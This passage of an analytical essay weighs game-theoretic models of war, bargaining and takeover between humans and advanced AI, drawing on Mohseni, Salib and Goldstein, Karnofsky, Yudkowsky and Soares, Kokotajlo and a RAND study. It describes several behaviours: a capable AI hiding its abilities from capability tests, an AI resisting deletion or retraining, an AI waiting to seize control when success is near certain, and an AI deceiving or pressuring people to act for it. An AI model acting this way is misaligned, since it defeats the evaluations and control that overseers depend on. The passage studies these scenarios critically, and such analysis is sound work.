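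Halting AI development can waste large gains. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, the AI gives human welfare a weight of at least 0.8 and its own goal the rest. At first it leaves people all the resources. More capable AI would make those resources so much more productive that people could be just as well off with 30 percent of them. With slightly more than 30 percent, people would be better off than before, and the AI would have nearly 70 percent for its own goal instead of none. But once the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it would leave people less than 30 percent unless its weight on human welfare was at least about 0.995. Humans expect to end up worse off, so they halt development.

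Mohseni repeated the calculation for 1,681 combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Humans halted wastefully in 65 percent of them when the AI gave human welfare no weight, and in 86 percent when the weight was 0.8. The share fell to 43 percent at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. Partial alignment could make wasteful halts more common because it gave people a better first agreement, and so more reason to protect it. The percentages depend on the range of cases Mohseni chose and are not estimates of how likely a halt would be.

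If the AI could bind itself at the start to giving humans a share in the second period, humans would never halt when continuing could benefit both sides. But someone would have to hold a much more capable AI to that promise later, so Mohseni thinks people should build any means of enforcing it while they still have leverage.

Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and on the use of AI to improve AI. Unlike relying on a promise, imposing a cap doesn't require people to trust the AI, but they must still control its development. The cap also has to be tight enough. Suppose humans' chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over seven periods, in six steps of 0.1, instead of all at once. Fighting at the start is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 7 = 4.48. Keeping the peace for one period is worth at most 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 6 = 4.36, so humans still do better to attack. If a cap halved each step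 to 0.05, keeping the peace for one period would be worth up to 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, and the motive to attack would disappear.

In this example, whether humans strike depends on how much power they expect to lose in total, so spreading the same loss over more periods isn't enough to prevent a strike. In practice, slower growth would give people time to improve their defences or work out enforceable promises, which the example leaves out. But a cap that people expect to fail in a few years does little to remove the motive to strike now. Salib and Goldstein note political, strategic and practical obstacles even to forbidding the most dangerous systems.

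### Why capable AI systems might hide their strength

To stop developing an AI in time, people have to know how capable it is. When two sides bargain over a fixed balance of power, a weak side gains by looking strong. But a side that is growing stronger may have an incentive to look weak, because looking strong could provoke a preventive attack or a halt to its growth.

Mohseni shows how this could make capability tests unreliable. In the model, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. People see only a test result. They would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, because it might be misaligned and the possible damage outweighs the benefit. A capable AI can hide its ability at some loss to itself, and the test detects the concealment with a certain probability.

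By this argument, people must let systems with low scores continue and halt those with high scores. If they halted systems with low scores, a capable AI would gain nothing by hiding its ability, so low scores would come only from weak systems, which people want to keep. If they let all systems continue, no AI would bother to hide its ability, so high scores would come from all the capable systems, which people want to halt. A capable AI must then choose between showing its ability, which gets it halted, and hiding it.

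Suppose an AI gains 10 if it is allowed to continue, loses 1 by hiding its ability, and faces a test that detects hidden ability 20 percent of the time. Hiding is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and honesty is worth 0. Honesty would be the better choice only if the test detected hidden ability more than 90 percent of the time. An aligned AI has the same reason to hide as a misaligned one, and a further reason if it knows that people would benefit from letting it continue. People therefore can't tell whether an AI is misaligned just because it hides its ability.

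The result requires highly capable systems to be fairly rare, since otherwise trusting a low score would be too risky. It also assumes that an aligned AI, as Mohseni defines it, cares how people fare and values its own continuation but has no particular objection to deceiving people. The result would not apply to an AI that cared a great deal about honesty, because it would be strongly averse to hiding its capabilities. Mohseni also cites research showing that people can make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, but this doesn't show that a model would do so unasked to avoid a halt.

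Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because that would reward a system for hiding what it can do. But people would then need evidence of alignment, which may be harder to get. Until they have it, a low capability score is least trustworthy when the system has the most to lose from scoring high.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Even without a shift in power, the two sides might attack because each is better off attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law could put humans and moderately powerful AI in this position. An AI company owns its systems and wants as much value from them as possible. If one system shares 40 percent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the company has good reason to delete or retrain the first system, and that system has reason to resist. The company keeps most of the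 benefit of a shutdown, but the AI might retaliate against anyone who would side with the company.

In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, so it need not be violent. An AI attack is anything that could stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each side aims to disempower the other permanently, because a rival that survives could strike back. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

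| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

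Only the order of the payoffs matters, and Salib and Goldstein derive it from their assumptions about attacks. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, and that attacks destroy some of what the two sides have. They also assume that attacking is better than waiting and defending, and that two attacks destroy more than one.

These assumptions also allow games other than the prisoner's dilemma. If a one-sided attack did so much damage that it was worth only 2,500 to the attacker, each side would prefer to ignore a peaceful rival but would still attack a hostile one. This is an assurance game, in which peace lasts as long as each side is confident enough that the other won't attack. If mutual attack were worse than surrender, for instance if it left each side with −1,000, the game would be chicken. Each side would then want to attack if it expected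 its rival to give in, but would prefer surrender to fighting a rival that attacked.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge both alternatives. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these games to escape. That makes it a sensible test for a remedy, but it doesn't show that humans and AI will be in one. They also give both sides equal payoffs, which assumes that the two are close to equal in power. Suppose a one-sided attack by a weak AI has a 10 percent chance of gaining 5,000 and otherwise gains nothing. The attack is worth 500 on average, far less than the 3,000 the AI gets if both sides keep the peace. Such an AI would attack only if it expected humans to attack it.

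### Whether rights would change the game

Threatening to punish an AI won't deter it if it already expects to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein propose giving it something to lose. They first consider a right not to be deleted or given new goals. With this right, an AI that obeys people who exploit it might get a payoff of 1,500 instead of nothing, leaving people 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to ignoring it.

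This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave people with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will keep their word. They give something up each time they improve its treatment, so they might withdraw the right later, especially if they feared that the AI was about to overtake them.

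Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights that make both sides richer. An AI with contract rights could agree to develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and tort rights would let it sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have all three. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts. Courts can enforce small contracts, though, and each one gives both sides a reason to make another.

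In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful one-sided attack. Trade can continue after that, whereas an attack ends it. Salib and Goldstein also cite studies of people and states, which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and that Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian shares in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade discourages conflict, but neither concerns a partner that could soon do without the other.

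Even with rights in place, attacking can still be a reasonable choice. Salib and Goldstein concede that the new game is an assurance game, in which each side does best to trade if the other will trade, and to attack if the other will attack. They expect both sides to trade because trade is worth so much more, but that depends on how much it is worth. If peaceful trade is worth only 5,001 in total, a side should risk it only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the other won't attack. At 6,000, it needs to be more than 50 percent sure, and at 10,000 about 17 percent is enough. Even if rights did nothing else, they could help by signalling that people intend to trade.

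Both sides also have to be fairly confident that trade will continue. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which would count future gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade had a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the expected total from trading would be 3,000 no matter how long the two sides hoped to continue, and attacking would yield more. This doesn't defeat the proposal, because real trades could be far more numerous and valuable than those in the model. Still, an AI that expects people to revoke its rights soon has little reason to keep the peace for the sake of later trades.

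Trade can weaken the motive for preventive war if humans share in the gains. Suppose that in the original two-period example, trade doubles next period's pot, but only if the sides remain at peace. Humans still need more than 0.28 next period to make waiting worthwhile. To get that much without trade, they had to secure over 60 percent of what peace saved, but with trade they need just over 10 percent because there is much more to share. If the AI is strong enough to keep all the gains, humans have the same motive for preventive war as they did without trade.

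The most serious objection is that trade restrains an AI only while the AI gains from it. Mohseni argues that these gains disappear as the AI becomes independent of people, and that rights then give it no reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy would fail if human labour stopped being valuable to AI, though they think comparative advantage could preserve that value for a long time. They also suggest that people could prolong the AI's incentive to hold back with a system that would destroy resources it wanted if it took over.

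Rights could also speed up the shift in power, since an AI could use its earnings to grow stronger. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights only on the condition that the AI doesn't use its resources to become more able to harm people. They would also deny it the right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. These limits make sense for safety, but they don't settle the hardest disputes, because an AI with open-ended goals would probably want to improve itself, and people would still have to detect whether it was doing so in secret.

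### Why a war might have no natural limits

Once a war begins, both sides usually have reason to limit it. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's home territory. Goldstein describes this as another assurance game. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

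Enemies often can't negotiate these limits, so they rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that stand out to both sides without discussion. For example, two people who can win a prize by separately choosing the same positive whole number tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline can be a focal point because it is a more obvious place for an army to stop than halfway across a plain, where the army could always go a little further. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons works in a similar way.

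Many of these limits depend on each side having something similar to lose. A government may spare enemy cities, hoping the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, no land and no clear equivalent of civilians, since any general-purpose system could join the fighting. They also wouldn't have to fear retaliation in kind for a biological attack. Distance would also offer little protection. Tit for tat, the policy of treating others as they have treated you, is hard to follow when neither side has an equivalent response.

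Human defences might have no obvious stopping point either. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND researcher's argument that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the whole internet. An AI couldn't easily tell whether such a shutdown was temporary or the start of an attempt to destroy it.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities in advance. People could separate civilian AI systems from military ones, give AI systems bodies, or set aside a territory for them, perhaps in Antarctica. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. Some of these measures could make war easier to limit but also more likely, because an AI with its own territory and military would be better able to fight.

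Humans and AI may also share more interests than Goldstein allows. An AI that depended on human technicians would have reason to spare them, and because both sides need electricity, a rule against attacking power stations could suit both. But that rule would last only while both sides needed the same grid, and an AI planning for independence might build its own.

The prospect of total war can also discourage a first strike. In the original two-period example, humans attack because they expect war to destroy only 20 percent of both pots. If they expected it to destroy more than about 29 percent, they would do better to accept peace, even though their position would be much weaker next period. The danger is greatest when humans expect a quick shutdown and get a much larger war. If the war destroyed 60 percent of both pots, the attack would be worth 0.64 to them, half of what they had expected.

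## How a far stronger AI could take control without a war

The prospect of war restrains an AI only if people can make the war destructive for it. AISafety.info, an educational website, suggests that an AI that wanted to control the world might obey or trade with people until it was much stronger than they were, then try to seize control. This scenario leaves open whether the AI would succeed and whether people would manage to fight back.

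### Decisive strategic advantage

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. In the bargaining model, the holder's *p* is close to 1 even if all its opponents join forces. The holder could be an AI, or a government or company that controls one. A very capable AI would not have this advantage if equally capable systems opposed it.

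*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky's essay on the blog Cold Takes, summarises Bostrom's imagined AI with "cognitive superpowers". Such an AI could improve itself through its own research, break into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, plan better than any human opponent and design weapons that would overpower human armies.

An AI that could do all this would almost certainly win a conflict, but it might suffer heavy losses or be unable to kill everyone. A state can be sure of victory and still lose half its army, and an army can take over a country without being able to find everyone who lives there. The AI's likely losses matter most for the thesis about war, because an AI that could win only with heavy losses would still have reason to bargain.

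### Why a takeover could be cheap

An AI can reduce the risk of a failed attempt by waiting. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of success if it acts today and would have a 99 percent chance next year, and its developers will delete it if it fails. If control is worth as much to it next year as now, it does better to wait unless there is more than about a 39 percent chance that someone will discover, retrain or replace it in the meantime. If its chance today were already 90 percent, it would gain much less by waiting, and even a 10 percent risk over the year would be enough reason to act now. An AI in a secure position can therefore wait until success is almost certain, but one that expects to be replaced soon may act earlier, when an attempt is more likely to fail or start a war.

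Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution. Most people who want to overthrow a government avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail and rise up when they see a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs before a takeover, but civil wars have warning signs too and can still break out very quickly.

Waiting helps the AI only if people don't use the time to prepare. They won't launch a preventive war against AI if they think of it as a tool rather than a rival. Karnofsky thinks people would do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it would be profitable. Systems that behaved well would take on more of the economy, including high-level business decisions, and might also operate robots and military drones. Most people would see this as commercial success, and the balance of power could shift a long way before anyone thought they were in a contest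 with AI.

An AI without a body also needs people to act for it, at least at first. It could pay them, deceive them, threaten them or make them promises it means to keep. One language model with an account on X asked its followers for money to hire a server, and *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), in AI Frontiers, reports that the model came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that people will give money to an AI, though giving it money is far from helping it take over. Institutions could be more useful than individuals. The law currently requires millions of people to side with an AI's owner. If the AI acted through that owner, for example by deceiving or pressuring a company's executives, the same law would require people to cooperate with the AI.

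Finally, an AI might have technology that nobody else has. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it had few of them at first. A technological lead is decisive only if its holder can produce enough of the new technology before others copy it or find a defence. Mass production takes factories and materials, which are hard to hide, so relying on new weapons could conflict with the need for secrecy.

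### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Bostrom's argument is about an AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity, because there could be so many copies of it. His example is a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely on a computer.

Training such a system takes far more computing than running a copy of it. Karnofsky takes his estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", and assumes that the system arrives around 2036. On these estimates, training takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each.

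Three hundred million copies of an AI would be equal to over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also work without breaks. Someone with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time, so the copies, working at human speed, could do as much as a billion people.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate instead, with training compute unchanged, lowers the number of copies to about 30 million. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would give a higher number than his, but for a system that arrives later.

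Humans would still outnumber several hundred million copies. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, which could quickly increase their number to billions. This growth is less certain than the first calculation, because the copies could rent only chips that already existed and would compete for them with everyone else who wanted to run AI.

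The argument also depends on the copies being on the same side. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems consistently coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would do so to other essays. If they do coordinate, companies and governments aren't protected by having their own AI, because all of it is against them. Otherwise, some systems might help defend people. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that there could be billions of highly capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that they might resist any single agent that tried to take over. AI systems with different goals would also have to trust each other to share control after a victory, which is the same commitment problem they have with people.

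Karnofsky accepts that people could also make a takeover harder by shutting down or attacking the few places that held most of the servers. The AI systems would need somewhere safe to run, and he thinks they could get it with help from human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's own computers. Their base might eventually become so dangerous that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

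If an AI's base is safe because attacking it would do the attackers too much harm, the AI is still only moderately powerful. On this route, it would pass through a period when war was possible before it became strong enough to win without one. It could avoid that danger only if people didn't realise how strong it was becoming.

Using less AI might not remove the danger either. If people restricted human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power, any system that escaped could use the rest. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

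### Yudkowsky and Soares on why humanity would lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, are more confident. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity would have no chance against an artificial superintelligence. As Kraus reports, they compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They expect a superintelligence to find strategies that rely on science people haven't discovered. The switches in computer chips are much faster than neurons, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human errors of reasoning.

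Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a far stronger AI would win. AI Frontiers explains their comparison with Stockfish, a chess program that can beat any human. Nobody can predict its exact moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. Similarly, they call the details of a conflict with AI a "hard call" and its result an "easy call". They suggest that even an AI about as clever as a moderate human genius would outcompete humanity, since it could copy itself almost instantly, whereas producing a human adult takes about 20 years.

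The chess comparison is weaker than it seems because chess players start with the same pieces, so skill decides the game. If Stockfish had only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, an ordinary club player would beat it. An AI that began with no money, factories or legal rights would also start far behind. Skill also has limits in simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a genius can't beat a careful child because both can find the best moves.

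AISafety.info accepts the second limit and says the argument works only where there are many possible strategies, including good ones that people have missed, but it considers the real world complicated enough. This seems right for persuasion, business and computer security, where people regularly find new methods. But that doesn't show how large an advantage those methods would give, or whether they would make up for starting with so little.

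AISafety.info also points out that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees in a fight even if the chimpanzees, which are physically stronger, matched them in number. But people rely on tools and knowledge that earlier generations built up. Even a very clever person would do badly alone and unarmed against a group of hostile chimpanzees. The comparison may still favour AI, since an AI trained on human writing would start with much of the knowledge that took people thousands of years to collect, though it wouldn't start with the tools.

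### Research time, hardware and electricity

Kraus points out that even a superintelligence might need a long time to develop new weapons. Suppose a technology takes people ten years to develop, four for thinking and six for building and testing. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would still need just over six years, and thinking even faster would save almost no more time.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would also need less testing. They argue that it would learn more from existing data, use better computer simulations, design its inventions to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If this cut the six years of building and testing by 90 percent, the whole project would take about seven months. Kraus agrees that these methods could save much time, but he doubts that they would make the most ambitious inventions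 easy, especially for an AI only moderately more intelligent than people. How much of the physical work an AI could skip probably depends on the technology. An AI that took control through persuasion and existing institutions would not need new weapons.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and takes over. Kraus notes that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes, with better security at AI companies and laboratories or with other AI systems checking its work. He finds it implausible that the story's world has no meaningful AI regulation and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic.

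These obstacles would help less if the AI could try again after a failure. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan has only a 33 percent chance. If the AI gets two independent attempts at every step, its chance rises to about 82 percent. Defences are therefore much more valuable if a failed attempt exposes the AI and leads people to act.

An AI also needs chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, which people provide for now. Until the AI can replace those people, they have leverage over it, and it has reason not to destroy what it depends on. But people would find it hard to cut off the supply if hospitals and water systems needed the same electricity, or if the economy depended on AI. The AI systems Karnofsky describes would also try to get their own factories and robots. The need for hardware makes an early takeover harder and a destructive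 one less attractive, but it offers little protection against an AI that takes control while leaving the economy running.

### What wars between unequal sides show

The stronger side in a war does not always win. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined this in a 2001 article and a 2005 book, both titled *How the Weak Win Wars*. He measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because powerful countries usually have commitments elsewhere. He counts a war as unequal if the halved figure is still at least five times the weaker side's.

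By this measure, the weaker side won 28.5 percent of 200 wars between 1800 and 2003. Its share of victories rose steadily:

| Period | Number of wars | Share won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the weaker side won some of these wars only in the sense that it survived.

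Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how the two sides fight. If both use conventional armies, the stronger one usually wins quickly. If the weaker side turns to guerrilla warfare and the stronger side keeps looking for conventional battles, the war drags on, and people in the stronger country lose patience. He calls a strategy direct if it targets the enemy's ability to fight, and indirect if it targets the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the wars, which lasted 2.7 years on average. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63 percent, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average.

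In Vietnam, the United States and its allies had about 53 times as much power as North Vietnam by this measure. American forces were overwhelmingly successful in large battles, so North Vietnam put more of its resources into the guerrilla campaign in the South. The United States withdrew in 1973 without achieving its main aim.

Cases like this give more reason to doubt that a strong side wins with few losses than to doubt that it can win at all. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, concluded in 1967 that forcing North Vietnam to give up would have meant virtual genocide. The United States could have done much greater harm but was not willing to go that far, and it was able to withdraw. An AI that feared people would delete it might not be able to withdraw, and it might be willing to accept much greater losses.

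Guerrilla warfare also depends on the enemy's restraint, since fighters who avoid battles leave their homes and families undefended. In 1900, Boer commanders in southern Africa were divided over whether to surrender to Britain, and their faith in British civility persuaded them to keep fighting. The British then held Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. In the Caucasus, Russia defeated Muslim guerrillas by cutting down the Chechen forests that protected them. Arreguín-Toft expects the stronger side to win when it answers guerrilla warfare with this kind of brutality. Opposition at home and intervention by other countries are the main deterrents to such brutality, but they might not deter an AI at all.

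Arreguín-Toft explains the weaker side's victories by strategy, but Souva (2007), in a review of his book, points out that countries don't choose their strategies at random. Geography, technology and the type of government all affect the choice, so they may explain part of what Arreguín-Toft attributes to strategy. Modern weapons, which arms manufacturers have long sold around the world, may also have helped the weaker side. But Arreguín-Toft found that weaker sides without outside support were still three times as likely to win when the two sides used different approaches as when they used the same one.

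We can't treat 28.5 percent as humanity's chance against a far stronger AI either. The data leave out weak countries that give in without fighting, and those that do fight may have unusually good reasons to expect success. The measure of power also ignores technology, so by that measure the cavalry regiment would be as strong as a modern regiment of the same size from an equally populous country.

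Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won over 70 percent of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. If states start wars because they expect to win, many have recently overestimated their chances. An AI might judge its chances better than political leaders do, but if it made the same mistake, a planned quick takeover could become a long war.

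### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

In the sixteenth century, Spanish expeditions of a few hundred people brought down empires of millions. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a small group can take over a much larger society. He says he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

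Hernán Cortés nearly failed. After his men killed the Aztec emperor, they had to fight their way out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and many of them died. The survivors found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering rebellion, and Cortés organised a wider uprising. Smallpox was killing people on all sides. Kokotajlo recounts that in the final assault of 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

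Spaniards therefore made up at most about 1 percent of the attacking army. They had 16 cannons, but it is hard to see how they could have won without their allies. Disease was also important, though the Spaniards had neither planned nor understood it. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was emerging from a civil war, and he too found local groups willing to help him against its rulers.

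These cases count against the idea that anyone who wants to take over must first be stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés needed only enough strength to be a useful ally in an existing conflict. An AI might take control similarly if governments were hostile to each other and each wanted its help. But these cases are poor evidence that greater intelligence is enough to win. The same strategy would be much less likely to work if people were united, or at least agreed not to accept an AI's help against each other.

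The conquest of Mexico was also a very large war, but Spain committed few of its own resources because other people did most of the fighting. An AI takeover could likewise require few of the AI's own resources and still involve a terrible war between human groups. In the thesis, war and one-sided disempowerment are alternatives, but both happened in Mexico.

The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. With the Aztecs defeated, the allies had much less to offer and little power to enforce the agreements. People who helped an AI in return for a promise of good treatment would be taking the same risk.

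### Whether an AI could kill everyone

None of these conquerors killed everyone they conquered, which would have been much harder than winning. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Its hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

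In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer explains the method of the study he led. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, assumed that an AI was trying to cause extinction and asked only whether it could succeed through nuclear war, disease or climate change. A catastrophe that left some people alive didn't count. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough for the species to recover, and killing 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000.

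The team concluded that even a war using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably not cause extinction. It considered a deliberately caused pandemic a plausible threat, but to kill everyone, the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, though a deliberate effort to cause far more extreme warming could. Vermeer describes causing extinction as very hard but not impossible, and he thinks it could not happen by accident.

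According to the study, an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that goal, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its plan, and kept operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is so uncertain.

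The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. One of its objections is that an advanced AI might use a method outside the three the team considered. A reader replied that a critic should be able to name such a method. That is a reasonable request, but examining known threats can't rule out others.

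The stronger objection is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the population. The Observatory argues that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The Dutch example has limits. Germany already had an army in the country, and its occupation ended after five years because larger countries kept fighting. Humanity would have no outside ally. The example shows that a population can give up control after losing very few people, but it doesn't show that whoever takes control can keep it.

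If an AI could keep control, much of the difficulty that RAND identified would disappear. Isolated communities are hard to reach while governments and armies are resisting, but an AI that controlled the world's transport and communications could find them much more easily, and it could take its time. It would still need to be able to operate without people.

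## Whether a far stronger AI would remove, keep or ignore people

An AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories would not need people, but that alone wouldn't give it a reason to kill them. Its choice would depend on what people could still offer it, what damage they could do, how much they controlled of what it wanted, and whether it cared about them. Mohseni's model of bargaining between humans and AI combines these factors.

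### What people could withhold or destroy

Mohseni compares a peaceful agreement with life before AI, rather than with war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. For people facing a far stronger AI, that might be very little, so they could accept a peaceful agreement and still be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

In the model, the two sides divide all the available resources, which count as 1. What an AI will leave to people if it doesn't care about them depends on three quantities:

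- *h* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, meaning the share of its output that it could still produce without human help.
- γ (gamma) is the loss that people could inflict on the AI if bargaining failed, as a share of the most it could produce.

Such an AI will accept an arrangement that leaves people better off than before only if

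*h* < (1 − θ) + γ

The right-hand side is human leverage. The AI would lose 1 − θ of its output if people stopped working for it, and γ if they fought it.

The size of *h* depends on how productively people can use resources. Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productively they use them, so each extra unit helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1) and a productivity of 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI lets people use resources ten times as productively, a tenth of the resources gives them the same welfare, so *h* is 0.1.

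| AI's independence (θ) | Loss people can inflict (γ) | Human leverage | Would an uncaring AI leave people a tenth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Possibly |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Possibly |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Possibly |

A fully independent AI that doesn't care about people will therefore leave them a tenth of its output only if it would lose more than that in a conflict. It would still be better off if people didn't exist, and it leaves them alone only because it would lose more than it gained by removing them.

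The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, but it can affect γ. If people could destroy 15 units of output, an AI that can produce 100 units would lose 15 percent of its output, but one that can produce 1,000 would lose only 1.5 percent. Sabotage that destroys a fixed amount therefore matters less as the AI becomes more capable. But wrecking a fifth of the AI's data centres would cut its output by about a fifth however capable it was, at least until it rebuilt them.

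The table's entry is "possibly" because enough leverage makes a good arrangement possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI could depend on people completely and still leave them worse off. Suppose it has nearly all the bargaining power and needs to leave people only 5 percent of resources to keep them working. If a breakdown in talks would reduce people's welfare to half its level before AI, they will accept the 5 percent, which leaves them with about 62 percent of that level.

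### How much an AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI's goodwill. Mohseni gives the AI a weight α (alpha) on human welfare and 1 − α on its own goal, so α is 0 for an AI that cares only about its goal and 1 for an AI that cares only about people. The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is how much of its goal it can produce with all the resources.

Leaving people the share *h* costs the AI κ*h* of its goal. In return, people get their former welfare, *b*, which is about 0.63. The AI gains from this only if α*b* is more than (1 − α)κ*h*. Rearranging gives the least alignment that could be enough:

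α ≥ κ*h* / (κ*h* + *b*)

With *h* at 0.1, the minimum rises quickly as the AI becomes more capable:

| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The last column is higher because an AI that can dictate terms considers each extra bit of resources separately. It will give people less than a tenth if the last part of that tenth would benefit them less than it would benefit the AI.

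These numbers depend on the choice of units, so they are less precise than they look. Suppose the AI makes paperclips and we count them in boxes of 100 instead of singly. An AI with a capability of 100 now has a capability of 1, and the minimum falls from 0.94 to 0.14, although the AI behaves the same way. A weight of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that an AI must be 94 percent good, and nobody could test a real system against that figure. In any fixed units, however, the minimum approaches 1 as capability grows.

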